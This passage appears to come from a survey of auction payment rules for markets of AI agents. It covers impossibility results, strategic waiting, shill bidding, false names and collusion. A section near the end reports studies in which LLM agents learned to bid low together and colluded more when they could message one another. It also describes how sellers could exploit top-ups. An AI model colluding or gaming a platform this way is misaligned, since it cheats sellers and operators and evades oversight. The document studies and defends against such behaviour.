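### Who keeps the opening price

The platform can recover its top-ups only if it keeps the opening price. Suppose the customer who brings in the report-writing task receives that price instead. Under the second-price rule, the customer gets 0.75 and the platform loses 0.20. Under CCV, the customer gets 0.55 and the platform breaks even. The agents' profits don't change, so the top-up is now a transfer from the platform to the customer.

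The platform could restore the earlier balance by charging the customer a fee of 0.20 per task. However, it would have to predict the top-up in advance, and the fee would drive away customers whose tasks have smaller gaps. A fee equal to the actual top-up would avoid this problem, but the customer would pay for any bubble.

### The three-way trade-off

Chang and colleagues compare the rules on three properties: truthful bidding is a dominant strategy for short-sighted agents, the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays, and the full value of a state flows back to the agent that produced it. They call the last property Bellman optimality. Each rule has two of the three.

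| Rule | Truthful bidding | Balanced payments | Full value passed back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | yes | no | yes |
| CCV | yes | yes | no |
| First-price | no | yes | yes, if agents bid their full valuations |

Strategic agents shade their first-price bids, so in practice the first-price rule can also fail to pass the full value back.

No other price based on the same auction would have all three properties. If the highest bidder wins and losers pay nothing, truthful bidding is a dominant strategy only when the winner pays the highest rival bid. Passing back the full value means that the seller receives the highest bid. Payments then balance only when these two bids are equal, as they are with exact duplicates.

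### Why a cleverer payment rule doesn't escape

Green and Laffont proved in 1977 that no rule can make truth-telling a dominant strategy, always choose the outcome with the highest welfare, and have payments that always sum to zero. This includes more elaborate rules that charge losers, add entry fees or make payments depend on every bid. Their theorem assumes that agents can have any valuations and that a dollar is worth the same to an agent however much money it has.

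In a sale with one seller and one buyer, the work costs the seller $c$ and the buyer values the result at $v$, where each is between 0 and 1. Truth-telling is a dominant strategy if, whenever $v$ is higher than $c$, the buyer pays $c$ and the seller receives $v$, but someone then has to add the missing $v-c$. Truth-telling remains dominant if the platform also charges each side a fee that depends only on the other side's report.

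If the seller's cost is 0.30, raising the buyer's valuation from 0.40 to 0.80 increases the deficit from 0.10 to 0.50. If the cost is 0.70, the deficit rises from 0 to 0.10. The seller's fee would have to rise by 0.40 in the first case and by 0.10 in the second, but it can depend only on the buyer's valuation, which changes identically in both cases, so no pair of fees covers the deficit exactly in every case.

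Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) used a weaker form of truthfulness, requiring only that honesty be best on average when the other side is honest. They also required that neither side expect to lose by taking part. They proved that even then, if the two sides have independent private valuations with overlapping ranges, no rule can complete every worthwhile trade without outside money.

A two-step chain with one agent per step fits this setting. With a reward of 1.00, the second agent values the file at 1.00 minus its own private cost, and the first agent has a private cost of producing it. If each cost is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, the best rule without a subsidy completes the task only when doing so would produce welfare of at least 0.25. This rule achieves 84% of the best possible welfare on average.

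The theorem does not apply to every market. In the ledger, the file is worth at least 0.70 to any writer and costs a researcher at most 0.15. If everyone knows those limits, a fixed price of 0.40 would always lead to a sale without a subsidy. The theorem matters most for tasks with thin margins, where the platform can't tell in advance whether the work is worth its cost.

### Rules that compromise

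One compromise is to leave some worthwhile work undone. McAfee's 1992 design, called trade reduction, does this in a market where many buyers and sellers trade identical items. Suppose four buyers value a file at 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.40, and four sellers have costs of 0.10, 0.20, 0.50 and 0.95. Pairing them in order gives three worthwhile trades and one that would lose money.

The platform tries the midpoint of the losing pair, 0.675, as a single price for everyone. The third buyer wouldn't pay that much, so the platform cancels the third trade. The two remaining buyers each pay 0.60, the cancelled buyer's bid, and the two remaining sellers each receive 0.50, the cancelled seller's cost. No trader can improve its price by lying, and the platform keeps 0.20. Cancelling the third trade loses 0.10 of the possible 1.50 in gains from trade.

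Babaioff and Nisan (2004) extended this approach to supply chains. Each stage runs its own two-sided auction, and the stages exchange information about costs and demand so that they all complete the same number of units. Suppose the platform has two report-writing tasks and each agent can do only one. A and C could do one task for a welfare of 0.85, and B and D the other for 0.55. Trade reduction cancels the second task, pays A 0.15 and C 0.30, and leaves the platform with 0.55, the same as in the ledger. The welfare loss is large here because there are only two tasks. With a hundred worthwhile tasks, cancelling the least valuable one would lose at most 1% of the total welfare.

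This method doesn't help an auction that sells one task at a time, because the only trade is the one the platform might have to cancel. To benefit, the platform would have to collect similar tasks and sell them together, which would delay them. These auction models also assume identical items, while language-model tasks vary widely.

Athey and Segal (2013) kept full welfare and balanced payments by giving up honesty as a dominant strategy. Their mechanism covers agents that learn private information over time. Whenever an agent's report changes the others' expected future earnings, that agent receives a payment equal to the change, funded by the others. If the agent reports honestly, these changes average zero, so the others have no reason to distort their own reports to avoid paying. Honesty is an equilibrium, provided that one agent's private information doesn't reveal another's.

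But agents may refuse to join if they expect to lose. In a one-sale version with a buyer's valuation and a seller's cost both uniform between 0 and 1, a buyer with valuation $v$ pays $1/3+v^2/2$ on average, so a buyer that values the item at 0.50 expects to pay 0.46 for 0.25 of value. The seller would have to fund any fixed refund to the buyer, and no refund would make every possible buyer and seller willing to join. Athey and Segal showed that sufficiently patient agents that expect to deal with each other indefinitely can still be willing to join, because future gains outweigh a loss in one round.

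The platform must also do much more to run this mechanism than to run an auction. It must know how likely each agent's possible costs are, compute the best plan from the agents' reports, and estimate every agent's future earnings under that plan. An operator that could do all this would already have the central planner that the chain of auctions was meant to replace.

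## Agents that look past the current auction: waiting, self-dealing and collusion

The truthfulness results for the second-price rule and CCV assume that an agent maximizes only its profit on the current transaction. An agent that looks further ahead may wait for the next task, bid on its own output under another name, or agree with its rivals to keep prices low. Gemp and colleagues train short-sighted bidders and leave malicious bidding and collusion to future work.

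### Waiting for a cheaper task

Suppose a platform sells two equal subtasks one after the other, and each of three agents can take on only one. The agents value a subtask at 0.90, 0.88 and 0.30, and the winner pays the second-highest bid, as under both the second-price rule and CCV. If everyone bids truthfully in the first auction, the strongest agent wins, pays 0.88 and earns 0.02. The second-strongest agent then wins the other subtask for 0.30 and earns 0.58. The strongest agent would have earned 0.60 by losing the first auction and winning the second at that price.

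An agent should therefore subtract the profit it expects from waiting before it bids. Robert Weber worked out how much, and Krishna's textbook *Auction Theory* gives the result. In this model, $N$ agents each want one of $K$ equal subtasks, and their valuations are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. *Joint-perturbation simultaneous pseudo-gradient* (2024) uses the first-price version as a test problem, with the platform announcing the winning bid after every round. In round $k$, an agent with valuation $v$ bids

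$$\text{first-price: }\ \frac{N-K}{N-k+1}\,v\qquad\qquad \text{second-price payment: }\ \frac{N-K}{N-k}\,v$$

In equilibrium the $K$ strongest agents win, and each agent bids its estimate of the highest valuation among the agents that will go without a subtask. With first-price payment, a bid matters only if it wins, so each agent makes this estimate assuming it is the strongest agent left. With second-price payment, a small change in the bid matters only if the agent ties with its strongest rival, so the agent makes the estimate assuming such a tie.

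In the example with three agents and two subtasks, an agent values a subtask at 0.90. It assumes a tie, which leaves one weaker rival whose valuation averages 0.45, so it bids 0.45. With first-price payment, it instead has two weaker rivals, and the lower of their valuations averages 0.30, so it bids 0.30.

| Agents | Subtasks | First-price bid, first round | First-price bid, last round | Second-price bid, first round | Second-price bid, last round |
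|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 33% of valuation | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| 10 | 2 | 80% | 89% | 89% | 100% |
| 10 | 8 | 20% | 67% | 22% | 100% |

Agents bid truthfully only in the last round under second-price payment, when they have no later auction to wait for. They shade their bids most when there are nearly as many subtasks as agents.

The average price is the same in every round. With three agents, the highest valuation averages 3/4, the middle one 1/2 and the lowest 1/4.

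| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First-price payment | 1/3 of the highest valuation: 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4 | 1/2 of the middle valuation: 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 |
| Second-price payment | 1/2 of the middle valuation: 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 | the lowest valuation: 1/4 |

Each agent bids a larger share of its valuation in round 2, but the strongest agent has already left, and the two effects cancel. *The Declining Price Anomaly is not Universal in Multi-Buyer Sequential Auctions* (2019) credits Milgrom and Weber with the general result that the current price is the best forecast of the next one. But prices in real sequential auctions often fall from one sale to the next, and economists have proposed several explanations, including bidders' dislike of risk.

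Waiting doesn't reduce welfare in this model, because the strongest agents still win, but it does reduce what sellers receive under the second-price rule. The top bid in the first round averages 0.375, while the top valuation averages 0.75, so the first seller receives half of what the winner thinks the work is worth.

A platform can avoid this by selling all the equal subtasks at once and charging every winner the highest losing bid. No winner can affect that price, so truthful bidding is again a dominant strategy for agents that want only one subtask. In the example, the agents with valuations of 0.90 and 0.88 would each pay 0.30. The platform can do this for separate tasks that arrive together, but not for successive steps of one task, because each step's state doesn't exist until the step before it is finished.

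### How much welfare a sequence of sales can lose

When agents differ in how many tasks they can take on, waiting can send work to an agent that values it less. *Limits of Efficiency in Sequential Auctions* (Feldman, Lucier and Syrgkanis, 2013) gives an example with two identical items sold one after the other by first-price auction. Buyer A wants both and values each at 9. Buyer B wants only one and values it at 5. If A wins the first item, B still bids for the second, so A pays 5 for each and earns 8. If A lets B have the first item, B drops out, and A gets the second for nothing and earns 9. A therefore lets B win, and welfare is 14 instead of 18.

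Second-price payment leads to the same outcome. *The Price of Anarchy of Two-Buyer Sequential Multiunit Auctions* (Ahunbay and Vetta, 2020) shows that a far-sighted buyer bids the value of the current item, plus its later profit if it wins, minus its later profit if it loses. A therefore bids 9 + 4 − 9 = 4 and loses to B's bid of 5. In an agent market, a strong general agent might similarly let a weak one win the first task and fill its capacity, so that the next task is cheap.

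Ahunbay and Vetta also proved limits on the welfare loss with two buyers and any number of identical items. Welfare is at least 63% of the best possible if each extra item is worth no more to a buyer than the one before. Without that condition, the guarantee falls to $1/T$ for $T$ items, or 20% for five items.

With more buyers and different items, the guarantees depend on the payment rule and on what the buyers want.

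| What buyers want | Sequence of first-price sales | Sequence of second-price sales |
|---|---|---|
| One item each | at least half of the best possible welfare | no guarantee |
| Any number, each worth the same whatever else the buyer wins | the best possible welfare | no guarantee |
| A mixture of these two kinds of buyer | the guarantee shrinks as the market grows | no guarantee |

Paes Leme, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2011), in *Sequential Auctions and Externalities*, proved the results in the first two rows. Their argument for the guarantee of one half runs as follows. Suppose the best plan would give an agent a task worth 0.90 to it, but the agent ends up with another task worth 0.50. The agent could have won the better task by slightly outbidding its winner, so the price of that task must have been at least 0.40. Each such loss is thus no larger than a price that some agent paid. No agent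 pays more in total than its tasks are worth to it, so the losses together are at most equal to the welfare the market achieved. In the worst example they found, the market loses one third of the best possible welfare. If agents choose their bids at random, the proven guarantee falls to a quarter.

Under second-price payment this argument fails because outbidding the winner can cost far more than the winner paid. Paes Leme and colleagues give an example with ordinary tasks followed by two special ones. In our numerical version, two strong agents value each of ten ordinary tasks at about 1.00, and a weak agent values each at 0.01. The strong agents are so closely matched that each would earn almost nothing if everyone bid truthfully. Instead, both bid zero on the ordinary tasks, and the weak agent wins them all. Each strong agent then gets one special task, worth 1.00 to it, for nothing because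 its rivals bid zero.

If a strong agent takes an ordinary task, everyone bids truthfully from then on. The agent would gain 0.99 but lose a free task worth 1.00, so it doesn't deviate. Welfare is about 2.10 out of a possible 12, and the share of possible welfare achieved falls towards zero as ordinary tasks are added. Under first-price payment, a strong agent couldn't get its special task for free, because a rival could take it by bidding 0.01.

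Paes Leme and colleagues also found an example with unlimited losses in which no agent's strategy is weakly dominated. Ruling out dominated bids therefore doesn't prevent such losses among far-sighted agents, although it leaves short-sighted agents with only truthful bids.

Feldman and colleagues showed that first-price sales also lose their guarantee when some agents want one task and others want many. In their example, two generalist agents would earn nothing by competing with each other for many contested tasks. Each generalist also wants one late task that the other doesn't, but a specialist that needs only one task values both late tasks almost as highly. The generalists can buy their late tasks cheaply only if the specialist has already bought something else. They therefore leave all the contested tasks to weak agents, which is the only way to get the specialist to buy earlier. The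 loss grows in proportion to the number of items or bidders, whichever is smaller. It can grow in the same way when every agent values each task separately but has a fixed budget.

These examples assume that every agent knows all the valuations and the order of sale, so they show what can go wrong but are a poor guide to what usually happens. According to *Optimistic-Conservative Bidding in Sequential Auctions* (2015), a well-chosen order of sale leads to the best possible outcome if each buyer wants only one item and follows a generalised version of the rule against overbidding.

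### Sellers that bid on their own output

An agent that has just produced a new state can also bid on it, openly or through a second account. Its gain depends on the payment rule. Suppose the two best outside bids for the state are 0.50 and 0.20. The table shows the agent's income from the sale, minus anything it pays itself as a buyer.

| | Seller doesn't bid | Seller bids 0.49 and loses | Seller bids 10 and wins |
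|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.50, and it keeps the state |
| CCV | 0.20 | 0.49 | 0, and it keeps the state |
| First-price | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0, and it keeps the state |

Under the second-price rule, a seller that bids 10 for its own output pays 0.50 as the buyer and receives 10 as the seller, and the platform funds the difference with a top-up of 9.50. A bid of 1,000 would bring in 999.50. The seller can then make a trivial change to the state and do the same again. If the platform caps a chain at eight steps, an agent that wins the first auction could buy its own output seven times and collect 66.50 without finishing the task. Duplicate agents don't prevent this, because an outside pair bidding 0.90 each would only reduce the top-up to 9.10.

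An owner can evade a ban on agents bidding on their own output by using a second account or a partner. The ban would also exclude an agent that is the best choice for two consecutive steps from the second one. The platform could let such an agent keep the state without an auction, so that no top-up arises.

A limit on the seller's income is more reliable. No state is worth more than the task's final reward, so the platform can refuse to pay a seller more than that per sale. With a reward of 1.00, the trick then earns at most 0.50 per sale against an outside bid of 0.50. Seven sales would still bring in 3.50, so the platform also needs a limit on the total top-up per task. This second limit can deny top-ups to honest sellers on tasks where the gaps between bids are large.

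Under CCV, the seller gains by bidding just below the winning bid, a practice known as shill bidding. Its bid of 0.49 replaces 0.20 as the second-highest bid, so the buyer pays 0.29 more. The risk is small because a seller that bids too high buys back its own output at no net cost and can offer it again.

Shill bidding can even help the chain. In the two-route example, CCV picks the worse route because agent A expects only 0.10 for output that its best buyer values at 0.90. If A knows its buyer well enough to place a shill bid of 0.89, it can expect 0.89 instead. It can then outbid its rival in the first auction, which raises welfare from 0.50 to 0.90.

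But shill bidding also hurts truthful buyers. If a buyer bids 0.90 in every similar state, sellers learn to place shill bids at 0.89, and the buyer's profit falls from 0.80 to 0.01. Over many tasks, the buyer would do better by bidding below its true value, even though truthful bidding remains its best choice in any one auction.

A platform can get some of the benefit without the deception by letting each seller announce a minimum price. Suppose only one agent can use a state, and its valuation is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Without a minimum, the seller receives nothing under CCV. The seller earns the most with a minimum of 0.50, which sells the state half the time and brings in 0.25 on average. The average value of the sale, counting a failed sale as zero, falls from 0.50 to 0.375 because some worthwhile sales don't happen, but the seller might not have done its work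 without any income.

Neither trick works directly under the first-price rule, because a losing bid doesn't change the price and a winning one only makes the seller pay itself. A seller could still influence buyers that learn from experience. One of Gemp and colleagues' bidding methods raises the bid after every loss. If such a buyer has a valuation of 0.90, starts by bidding half of it and raises its bid by about 10% after each loss, three purchases by the seller would move its bid from 0.45 to about 0.61. These purchases would delay the sale but cost the seller no money.

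Buyers can use false names too. In an auction of a single state, a buyer's second account can only raise the price the buyer pays. But if a platform requires two bidders at every step, an owner can meet the requirement with an account that always bids zero.

False names do more damage when a platform sells several items together with VCG payments, which charge each winner for the loss it causes the others. Suppose customer X values two computing slots together at 1.00 and has no use for one alone, while customer Y values the pair at 0.60. If both bid honestly, X wins and pays 0.60. If Y instead registers two names that each bid 1.00 for one slot, Y wins both slots and pays nothing, because removing either name would leave the other bidders no better off. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara proved in 2004 that no combinatorial auction can both prevent bidders from gaining by using false names and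 always choose the allocation with the highest total value.

### Rings of buyers

Buyers can also form a ring, in which they agree not to compete. Marc Robinson argued in 1985 that a ring is stable under second-price payment but not under first-price payment. In the report-writing example, writer C values the file at 0.90 and writer D at 0.70. Under CCV, they agree that C will bid 0.90 and D will bid zero, so C pays nothing. D has no reason to cheat, because it could win only by paying 0.90 for something worth 0.70 to it.

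Under the first-price rule, C benefits from the ring only if it bids very little, say 0.01. D can then break the agreement by bidding 0.02 and earn 0.68. To prevent this, C would have to pay D at least 0.68, which leaves C with at most 0.21, only 0.01 more than it earns by competing.

| | C pays | Seller receives | Platform's top-up | D's profit from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price, no ring | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.20 | |
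| Second-price, ring | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.20 |
| CCV, no ring | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | |
| CCV, ring | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.20 |
| First-price, no ring | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | |
| First-price, ring | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.68 |

The cost of the ring falls on the platform under the second-price rule and on the seller under CCV. If the ring pushed the price to zero under CCV, no researcher would produce the file, because the work would earn nothing. A ring that plans ahead would therefore have D bid just enough to keep the researchers working, and the two writers would still get almost all of the profit.

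The second-price rule also allows a buyer and a seller to cheat the platform together. If C bids 10 instead of 0.90, it still pays 0.70, but the seller receives 10 and can share the extra 9.10 with C. The platform can't detect this by checking ownership, because the agents have different owners and C does need the file.

If a ring only holds down the price, competition from outside the ring limits how far the price can fall. If a third writer outside the ring values the file at 0.60, C and D can lower the price only from 0.70 to 0.60. The platform can supply this competition by entering its own model in the auction. *From the Social Choice Problem to a Collusion-Proof Tendering Mechanism* (2026) similarly argues that first-price tendering can tolerate small groups of cooperating bidders if enough others remain, and describes VCG as "highly vulnerable to collusion".

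Robinson's comparison covers one auction at a time. When the same bidders meet repeatedly, they can punish cheating by competing harder later, which can sustain a first-price ring too. Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) worked out some of these repeated equilibria in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*. If all bids are public, identical low bids are slightly easier to sustain under first-price payment. If only the winner's name is public, bidders can take turns winning, which seems easier to sustain under second-price payment.

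### Low bids without an agreement

Learning algorithms can end up bidding low without being told to cooperate, and the first-price rule is more prone to this. Banchio and Skrzypacz tested pairs of simple Q-learning agents, which keep a running estimate of each bid's profit and mostly choose the bid with the highest estimate. Both agents valued the item at 1 and could bid in steps of 0.05. In a single auction, the only equilibrium is for both to make the highest available bid. Over 1,000 experiments of a million auctions each, second-price bidders reached this competitive level, while first-price bidders ended up bidding 0.24 on average.

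The researchers ran further simulations to separate several possible causes. The main one was how the winner behaves after trying a higher bid. Suppose both agents bid 0.20 and one tries 0.60. Under second-price payment, it wins and still pays 0.20, so it has no reason to lower its bid, and its rival must bid more than 0.60 to win again. Under first-price payment, the winner learns that 0.25 would also have won and cost less. It lowers its bid, and both agents soon return to bidding low.

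Telling bidders the lowest bid that would have won made first-price bidding competitive again. Google began to provide this information when it switched its advertising exchange to first-price auctions. If both agents have been bidding 0.30 and one moves to 0.40, the information shows its rival that 0.30 would now lose every time, and the rival immediately lowers its estimate of what that bid earns. Without the information, the rival keeps its old, favourable estimate, and both agents tend to return to 0.30. Adding a third bidder raised revenue but didn't eliminate the low bids.

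If the winners at three consecutive steps of a chain each paid 24% of their valuations, the first sale price would be about 1% of the final reward. No one has run this experiment with resale, and Banchio and Skrzypacz's agents were identical and had fixed valuations. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (2023) also stresses that the result comes from specific, symmetric Q-learning agents.

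*Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* (Rawat, 2023, revised 2026) tested the comparison with several kinds of algorithm. In its second-price auctions, the seller receives the second-highest bid, as under CCV.

| Bidding algorithm | First-price revenue compared with second-price |
|---|---|
| Q-learning, fixed valuations | 0.8% higher |
| Q-learning, valuations linked across bidders | 11.0% lower |
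| LinUCB, which predicts each bid's profit from the circumstances | 19.0% lower |
| Thompson sampling, which tries bids in proportion to the chance that they are best | 8.7% lower |
| Budget pacing, which scales bids to make a budget last | 9.0% higher |
| Budget pacing with a feedback controller | 28.7% higher |

The two rules earned almost the same revenue when valuations were fixed, the setting closest to Banchio and Skrzypacz's. In all four experiments without budgets, the number of bidders affected revenue more than the payment rule did. Agents in a market for language-model work may well have tight budgets, and Rawat's results suggest that the first-price rule could then earn sellers more. Rawat calls the low bids "bid suppression" and doesn't claim that the algorithms cooperated, because poor exploration and careful budgeting can lower revenue by the same amount.

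Some more careful learning algorithms have revenue guarantees. A bidder has no swap regret if it couldn't have done noticeably better by replacing every use of one bid with another, for example by bidding 0.30 whenever it bid 0.25. *Revenue Guarantees of No-Swap-Regret Dynamics in First Price Auctions* (2026) gives the first polynomial rates at which revenue converges when every bidder learns this way. But such algorithms are complicated, and *Gradient Dynamics in First-Price Auctions* (2026) notes that earlier theory had not shown that simple no-regret learners reach the second-price outcome.

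Language models can also bid low, and small changes to their instructions affect their bids. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), by Fish and colleagues, had pairs of GPT-4 agents play 300 rounds of a first-price auction with equal, fixed valuations. Both sets of instructions asked for maximum long-run profit, but one included a reminder that lower bids mean lower payments, and the other that higher bids win more often.

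With the first reminder, each agent earned 11.5% of its valuation per round on average, so the seller received about 77% of the item's value. With the second, the agents earned 0.6% each and the seller received about 99%. All the agents were told the lowest bid that would have won, so the feedback that made Q-learning agents competitive didn't prevent low bids here. The model dates from 2023, and the experiment had no second-price version for comparison.

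In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025), where buyers and sellers both post offers, sellers running on GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet colluded more when they could message one another, though they often earned less overall when they did so. Oversight reduced collusion, but pressure to act urgently could sustain it.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that collusion between price-setting agents weakened as the number of competitors rose to four or five, and when the agents differed in patience or data. Differences in model size alone had little effect, and a plain instruction not to collude reduced collusion in many cases. Duplicate agents add competition to a step, but they may also create a risk of collusion because they are as similar as bidders can be.

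Low bids alone don't show that a bidding ring exists. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, point out that a cartel holds only if its members punish cheating. To test for punishment, they copy a running market, force one agent to cheat for one round in the copy, and compare its rival's behaviour in the two versions. If two sellers charge 1.81 and one drops to 1.63 in the copy, a rival that enforces the cartel also cuts its price, so the cheater loses money.

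In pricing and trading games, small language models trained against copies of themselves learned fixed rules and ignored their rivals. Only one of nine prompted language-model agents in the pricing game punished a price cut. Models trained against a rival that undercut them learned to match its cuts, which was enough to enforce high prices in four of nine training runs.

A platform could adapt the test to auctions by raising one agent's bid in a copy of the market. If rivals respond with higher bids that make the increase unprofitable, the agents are colluding, and the platform needs to separate them or bring in outside bidders. If rivals don't respond, a single new agent that looks for profitable bids can win the work by bidding slightly more, and the price should rise without further intervention.

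## Training agents to bid, and what happened under each rule

A bidding agent has to learn what a state is worth to it and how much of that value to bid. Two groups of researchers have put learning agents into markets under all three payment rules. In 2020 the first group used tiny simulated worlds, and in 2026 the second extended the work to tasks that language models carry out.

### The 2020 simulations

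Chang and colleagues gave each agent a neural network that chose its bid, and trained the network with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method. Each agent's reward was its own profit, so agents in the same environment learned to bid differently under different payment rules.

The simplest environment, the Market Bandit, has one auction and no resale. Four agents compete, and the winner collects a fixed reward, from 0.2 for the worst agent to 0.8 for the best. A truthful bid equals the agent's reward, so bidding errors are easy to see. Without resale, a bidder's profit is the same under the credit-conserving Vickrey (CCV) rule as under the second-price rule.

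Without a duplicate, the best agent, whose true reward is 0.8, faces a rival whose reward is 0.6. Under second-price payment, any bid above 0.6 earns it the same 0.2, so it has no incentive to bid 0.8. A duplicate creates that incentive, because a bid of 0.7 would lose to the copy's 0.8. Across three runs with different random seeds, the learned bids came closest to the true rewards with second-price payment and duplicates.

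The Chain environment adds resale. Agents move a state through several steps, and a reward of 0.8 arrives only at the end, so an early agent can learn what its move is worth only from what the next agent pays. Chang and colleagues ran this environment with five seeds and found large differences between the payment rules.

Without duplicates, bids stayed near zero under CCV and the first-price rule but rose above the true values under the second-price rule. Adding duplicates fixed the low bids but not the second-price bubbles, and CCV with duplicates performed best. Adding duplicates also got CCV out of its loop in the Duality world.

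Random variation in the bids may explain why the bubbles survived. Suppose a state is worth 0.80, and an agent and its duplicate each bid a random amount between 0.75 and 0.85. The higher bid averages 0.817 and the lower 0.783. Under the second-price rule, the seller receives the higher bid, so the agents a step earlier learn to overvalue the state by 0.017. Their own bids vary too, which adds a similar error at the next step back. The buyer pays only the lower bid, so it makes a small profit and has no reason to bid less. Under CCV, the seller receives the lower bid, so the errors push prices down.

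### A bid in two parts

Gemp and colleagues separated the two things a bidder has to learn. The small neural network beside each language model estimates a valuation and a shading factor, and the bid is their product:

$$b_i(s)=\xi_i(s)\,v_i(s)$$

A shading factor of 1 is a truthful bid.

When an agent wins, it later observes a payoff $x$, which is its resale income (or the final reward) minus the cost of its work. The network predicts both the average payoff $v$ and the typical error $\sigma$, and training reduces

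$$\frac{(x-v)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\ln\sigma$$

The first term penalises a wrong prediction, more heavily if the network reported a small error. The second term penalises large reported errors, so the network can't avoid the first penalty by always reporting one. If an agent has earned 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 from similar states, the best prediction is 0.90 with an error of about 0.04.

Only the winner sees a payoff, so an agent whose first attempts went badly may estimate a low value, stop winning and never learn that its estimate was wrong. Raising the shading factor can't fix this, because the factor stays below 1 and the bid therefore stays below the estimate. The random removals that Chang and colleagues used and the guaranteed first win that Qi and colleagues give newcomers both prevent this.

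### Four ways to learn how far to shade

The shading factor should be just high enough for the agent to outbid its best rival, but the agent learns only whether it won or lost. Gemp and colleagues tested four methods for first-price bidding.

Mirror descent uses the simplest rule. After each auction, the network moves towards a new target:

$$\xi_{\text{target}}=\begin{cases}\xi\,e^{-\eta}&\text{after a win}\\ \xi\,e^{+\eta}&\text{after a loss}\end{cases}$$

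The step size $\eta$ is the network's current estimate of its own error, so an agent changes its bid more when its estimate of a state's value is uncertain. The method uses payoffs to correct the valuation and, separately, wins and losses to correct the shading.

The rule has a side effect when only two agents compete. For example, suppose agents A and B value a state at 0.90 and 0.70, both start with a factor of 0.5, and both move all the way to their targets with a step of 0.1.

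| Auction | A's factor | A's bid | B's factor | B's bid | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.450 | 0.500 | 0.350 | A |
| 2 | 0.452 | 0.407 | 0.553 | 0.387 | A |
| 3 | 0.409 | 0.368 | 0.611 | 0.428 | B |
| 4 | 0.452 | 0.407 | 0.553 | 0.387 | A |

From here the market repeats the second and third auctions. Each time one agent raises its factor, the other lowers its own by the same proportion, so the price stays near 0.42, although B would gain from winning at any price below 0.70. B wins half the auctions even though A values the state more. Adding a third agent makes the price rise, because two losers then raise their factors each time the winner lowers its own. If the third agent values the state at 0.65, the price rises to about that level.

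Agents that follow the gradient of their expected profit do better in theory. *Gradient Dynamics in First-Price Auctions* studies online gradient ascent, in which an agent shifts probability towards the bids that would have earned more against its rivals' current behaviour. If the two strongest agents learn this way and nobody overbids, the average price is eventually no more than two bid steps below the second-highest valuation. With valuations of 90 and 70 cents and bids in whole cents, the average price tends to 70 and welfare to 90. The theorem assumes a single item with the same valuations in every round. Each agent must also know the expected profit of every possible bid, whereas mirror descent requires only the result of the auction.

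Thompson sampling treats the best rival's bid as uncertain. The agent keeps a bell-shaped belief about the winning threshold, draws one value $z$ from it with mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma_\ell$, and turns it into a shading factor between 0 and 1:

$$z\sim\mathcal N(\mu,\sigma_\ell^2),\qquad \xi=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Because the draws fall evenly on both sides of the estimate, even an agent that has located the threshold exactly draws a losing bid half the time. Gemp and colleagues found that, with two agents per step, worse competitors won so many auctions that the chain often broke. Adding more agents makes it more likely that at least one good agent draws a high bid. If equally able agents each independently draw a low bid half the time, all of them draw low in 25% of auctions with two agents and in 6% with four.

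The Bayes-optimal method holds the same belief but picks the factor with the highest expected margin:

$$\xi=\arg\max_{\xi'}\;(1-\xi')\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{logit}(\xi')-\mu}{\sigma_\ell}\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ gives the believed chance of winning, and the logit converts a factor back to the scale of the belief. Suppose the belief centres on a threshold of 0.78 with a very wide spread of 2. The best factor is then about 0.57, at which the agent expects to win 31% of the time. When it loses, the result matches its prediction, so training narrows the belief without moving its centre. Bidding the best factor under its beliefs gives the agent too few surprising results to learn from, so it becomes sure of a threshold it has hardly tested.

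PPO, the method from 2020, samples the factor from an adjustable distribution and makes a choice more likely if it earned more than usual. "Usual" is a moving average of past profits:

$$A_t=U_t-\bar U,\qquad \bar U\leftarrow 0.99\,\bar U+0.01\,U_t$$

Early in training, bids are low and winners earn a lot. Suppose the average reward has reached 0.20 when rivals start to bid more. If the agent tries a higher factor and still loses, it earns nothing, which is 0.20 below the average. If it wins with a margin of 0.05, that is still 0.15 below the average. Both results discourage the higher bid, although the second was profitable. The average adapts slowly, taking 69 updates to lose half the weight of its old level. Gemp and colleagues found that PPO bidders consequently bid too little as the market matured.

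### The translation chain

Gemp and colleagues first tested the three payment rules on the translation puzzle, in which agents translate a text from one language to another for a reward of $1.00. They ran each rule with one, two or four agents per language pair and averaged the results over three trials. Tasks had several target languages, so different translations could pass through the same intermediate text.

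With one agent per pair, many steps had a single buyer. The Spanish text had only one possible buyer, whatever the task. Other texts had two eligible translators, but only one led to the language the task needed, so the other bid zero. Counting eligible agents would have missed some single-buyer steps.

Under the second-price rule, this led to the $0.88 top-up on the Spanish text. The buyer's estimate behind that figure was good, since the researchers calculated from the bids for the English text and the agent's own cost that the Spanish text should be worth about 0.85.

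The other two rules failed completely, because lone buyers paid sellers little or nothing. Under mirror descent, a first-price bid can fall quickly, since an agent that never loses only lowers its factor. With a step of 0.1, twenty wins in a row cut the bid to 14% of its starting value.

The failure then spread to earlier steps. The French-to-Spanish agent could no longer cover its costs and went bankrupt, as did the English-to-German agent. That reduced the number of buyers for the English text and left more steps with a single buyer, where prices also fell to nothing. Because every translation cost something, no route could cover its costs.

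Adding competing agents made the market work again under all three rules. With two agents per pair, first-price bidders that used mirror descent or PPO found the cheapest route, at $0.04, without any top-up. Thompson sampling and the Bayes-optimal method still did poorly, but all four methods succeeded with four agents per pair.

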